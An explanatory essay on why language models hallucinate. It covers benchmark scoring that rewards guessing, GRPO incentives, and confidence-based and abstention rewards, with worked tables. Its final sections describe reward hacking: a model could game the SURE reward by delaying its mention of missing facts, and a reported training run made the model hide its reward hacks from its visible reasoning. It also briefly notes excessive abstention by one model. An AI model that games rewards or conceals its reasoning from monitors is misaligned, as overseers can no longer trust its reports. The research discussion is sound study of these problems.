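*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam in which a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. The expected score of a guess is its probability of being right, so guessing instead of abstaining never lowers the expected score.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. One model knows 60 of the answers and abstains on the rest. Another knows the same 60 but guesses on the other 40 and gets about 10 right. The second model scores about 70 and ranks higher, although it gave about 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

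The argument has three premises: abstaining earns nothing, some answer has at least a small chance of being right, and the model acts to maximise its score. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score higher on average by guessing at 5% confidence than by abstaining. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

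In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular tests were scored. Nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could still get a lower rating than a fair reply containing made-up facts.

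This explains why a model might guess, but not why it lacks the right answer. Kalai and colleagues trace many of those errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the facts that appear once give an estimate of how many never appear. A model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but the usual scoring doesn't reward that.

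### Changing the tests

Kalai and colleagues propose instructing the model to answer test questions only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the same rule as in the decision experiments. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model with 70% confidence would gain 0.1 points on average by ignoring the instruction and answering.

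They want the prompt to state the threshold because an unstated penalty favours whichever model happens to have the right level of caution. With stated thresholds, a single model could do best at all of them by adjusting how often it answers. They also want the main tests changed, since adding a few tests for made-up facts would have little effect while most well-known scores still rewarded guessing.

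Several tests published in 2026 score abstention, including *EarthRecord*, *AgentAbstain* and *TRAPSBench*, but they add to the older tests rather than change them. It is unclear whether any of the ten tests has changed its main score since 2025. RiskEval, run in 2026, had to add its own penalties to HLE and GPQA.

### From test scores to behaviour

A scoring rule affects a model only if it influences how developers train it. Reinforcement learning makes the connection direct, because the model attempts each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In GRPO, the method that Tsvilodub and colleagues used, the strength of this push depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

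advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. One guess is right, four are wrong, and three attempts end in "I don't know". If the right answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct guess then has an advantage of +2.65, and each of the other seven attempts has −0.38, measured in standard deviations from the average. Training therefore discourages each abstention as much as each wrong answer. If all eight attempts earn 0, none has an advantage, so the pressure against abstaining comes from questions where guesses sometimes succeed.

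This would also help explain why models write doubts in their reasoning traces but leave them out of their answers. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model loses no reward by writing in its trace that a fact is missing and then guessing in its answer.

The incentive argument doesn't explain everything. In RiskEval, models answered almost as often when the prompt stated a large penalty for wrong answers, although abstaining would have scored more. Training without penalties may have led them to keep answering even when the scoring rule changes, but that is a claim about how training generalises and doesn't follow from the incentive argument. Kalai and colleagues say only that existing models "may or may not" adjust to stated thresholds.

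The timing in the Tülu 3 models is another difficulty for the argument, because abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped before the stage with verifiable rewards. The argument also doesn't predict excessive caution, such as GPT-6 Astra's abstentions on answerable *EarthRecord* questions, so developers evidently train for other things besides test scores.

Kalai and colleagues also leave out questions whose answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, such as the dog's weight in the prednisone example. They define an error using only the prompt and the reply.

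### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward instead of the test. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts.

| Reported confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
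|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so reporting the true probability is optimal and earns p². If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

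Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, an honest report at 70% would earn −0.21 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, the highest possible score. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty, another common way to grade forecasts, causes a similar problem, because an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right would earn about −0.23 on average, less than a deliberately wrong one.

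This reward encourages honest reports of confidence, but it doesn't make abstention worthwhile. If "I don't know" is scored as an answer that isn't right, given with a confidence of 0, it earns 0. A guess with honestly stated confidence earns p² on average, which is never below zero, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.01. Developers could make abstention worthwhile by giving it its own reward. If it earned 0.25, for example, a model would do best to answer only when p was above 0.5.

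### What the confidence reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without the information it needed. The table compares the trained model with the original and with a copy trained only to give right answers. The HotpotQA test questions came with both paragraphs, and the other six test sets cover trivia, maths, science and common sense.

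| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 points |

The confidence reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. The copy trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 37 points and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have exactly that calibration error and AUROC. On the other sets, the copy's 54% accuracy and 46-point calibration error also match what constant 100% confidence would produce.

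The model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones, though only moderately (AUROC 0.69). The token probabilities of the copy trained only for correctness did this about as well (AUROC 0.72) but were far too high. Damani and colleagues attribute the high probabilities to the model usually settling on an answer while reasoning.

The trained model also wrote an analysis of where it might be wrong before it reported its confidence. When the researchers told it to skip this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 to 9 points. Adding an analysis to the copy trained only for correctness reduced that copy's error from 37 to 34 points. The reward therefore reduced the error much more than the analysis did. Because the analysis came after the answer, it could improve the reported confidence but not the answer.

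Results in maths were similar. With the confidence reward, accuracy was 72.7% and the calibration error was 10 points, compared with 72.9% and 26 points without it. The researchers also tried starting the training with 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This produced the best calibration, but accuracy on non-maths questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model lost some of what it had learned.

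On unfamiliar subjects, the model still assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The study didn't test whether stating confidence honestly leads the model to abstain, because the required format always included an answer. A program could withhold low-confidence answers, but an average error of 21 points on new subjects would make any threshold unreliable.

### Credit for noticing that a fact is missing

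Tsvilodub and colleagues did give credit for abstaining, and also rewarded models for stopping soon after they noticed that information was missing. Their reward, called SURE, is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where a is 1 if the model correctly answers an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The trace has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to identify missing information. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, finds that sentence.

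Suppose a model working on the payphone question writes in its fifth sentence that a rate is missing, continues to sentence 20 and then abstains. It earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after sentence six, it earns about 0.92. If it continues to sentence 20 and makes up a price, it earns 0.125.

The researchers trained three reasoning models with about 4 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Phi-4 and Nemotron families, and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. For comparison, they trained the models with a reward for correct outcomes only, and with the same reward minus a penalty for long traces. The table shows averages over the four models.

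| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens per trace, unanswerable | Tokens per trace, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Correct outcome | −2 points | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Correct outcome, length penalty | −9 points | 243 | 275 |
| SURE | −3 points | 591 | 689 |

SURE shortened the traces by 44% on average and slightly reduced accuracy. The paper's abstract gives the average gain in abstention as 14.7%, but its results section gives 0.175, or 17.5 points, and doesn't explain the difference.

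All three rewards made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, including the one that ignored the length of the trace. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving credit for correct abstentions, not from rewarding efficiency as the paper's title suggests. This supports the incentive argument, because the reward for correct outcomes was still all-or-nothing but now counted abstaining as the right response to some questions.

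Tsvilodub and colleagues speculate that SURE preserves accuracy because it reinforces the way a model already reasons and cuts only the reasoning that comes after the model finds a gap. A plain length penalty shortens everything. Telling the 4B models in the prompt that the task was very important lengthened their traces on unanswerable questions by 354 tokens after SURE training, but by only 103 after training with the length penalty, which fits this explanation.

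The improvement may not carry over fully to other settings. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, and the prompt always included a warning that information might be missing. The same language model judged replies in training and in testing, so the models may partly have learned what that judge accepts. Under SURE, abstaining also counts as a failure when a question is answerable but the model doesn't know the answer, while a guess might succeed.

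### Training on the words of doubt

SURE depends partly on what a model writes in its reasoning trace, so a model could score higher by waiting until its last sentence to mention the missing fact. That would make k equal n and remove the deduction. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models had not learned to do this. The first mention stayed in roughly the same place in the smaller models and came earlier in the 8B model.

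Pressure on a model's written reasoning during training can make the model less likely to mention reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In a training run at Google, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

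Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%, so the drop in such words doesn't mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the text caused the drop. This was a small run and not part of any production model.

Google's run did not measure hedges, but the same thing could happen to them. If developers penalised "I am not sure of her weight" in a trace, a model might stop writing the sentence but still guess the weight. The user would then get the same dose without the warning. Rewarding hedges could instead lead a model to put "perhaps" in every answer. In the experiment by Ziabari and colleagues, preference training on deliberate answers increased hedging, without evidence that the hedged answers were wrong more often.

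The reward that Damani and colleagues used is harder to cheat because it compares reported confidence with whether the answer was right. Overstating doubt lowers the average reward as much as understating it by the same amount. Developers could score hedges the same way by assigning each one a probability. But the evidence on hedges suggests that most models don't use "likely" and "possibly" consistently enough across subjects for this to work well, so it is easier to train a model to state a number.
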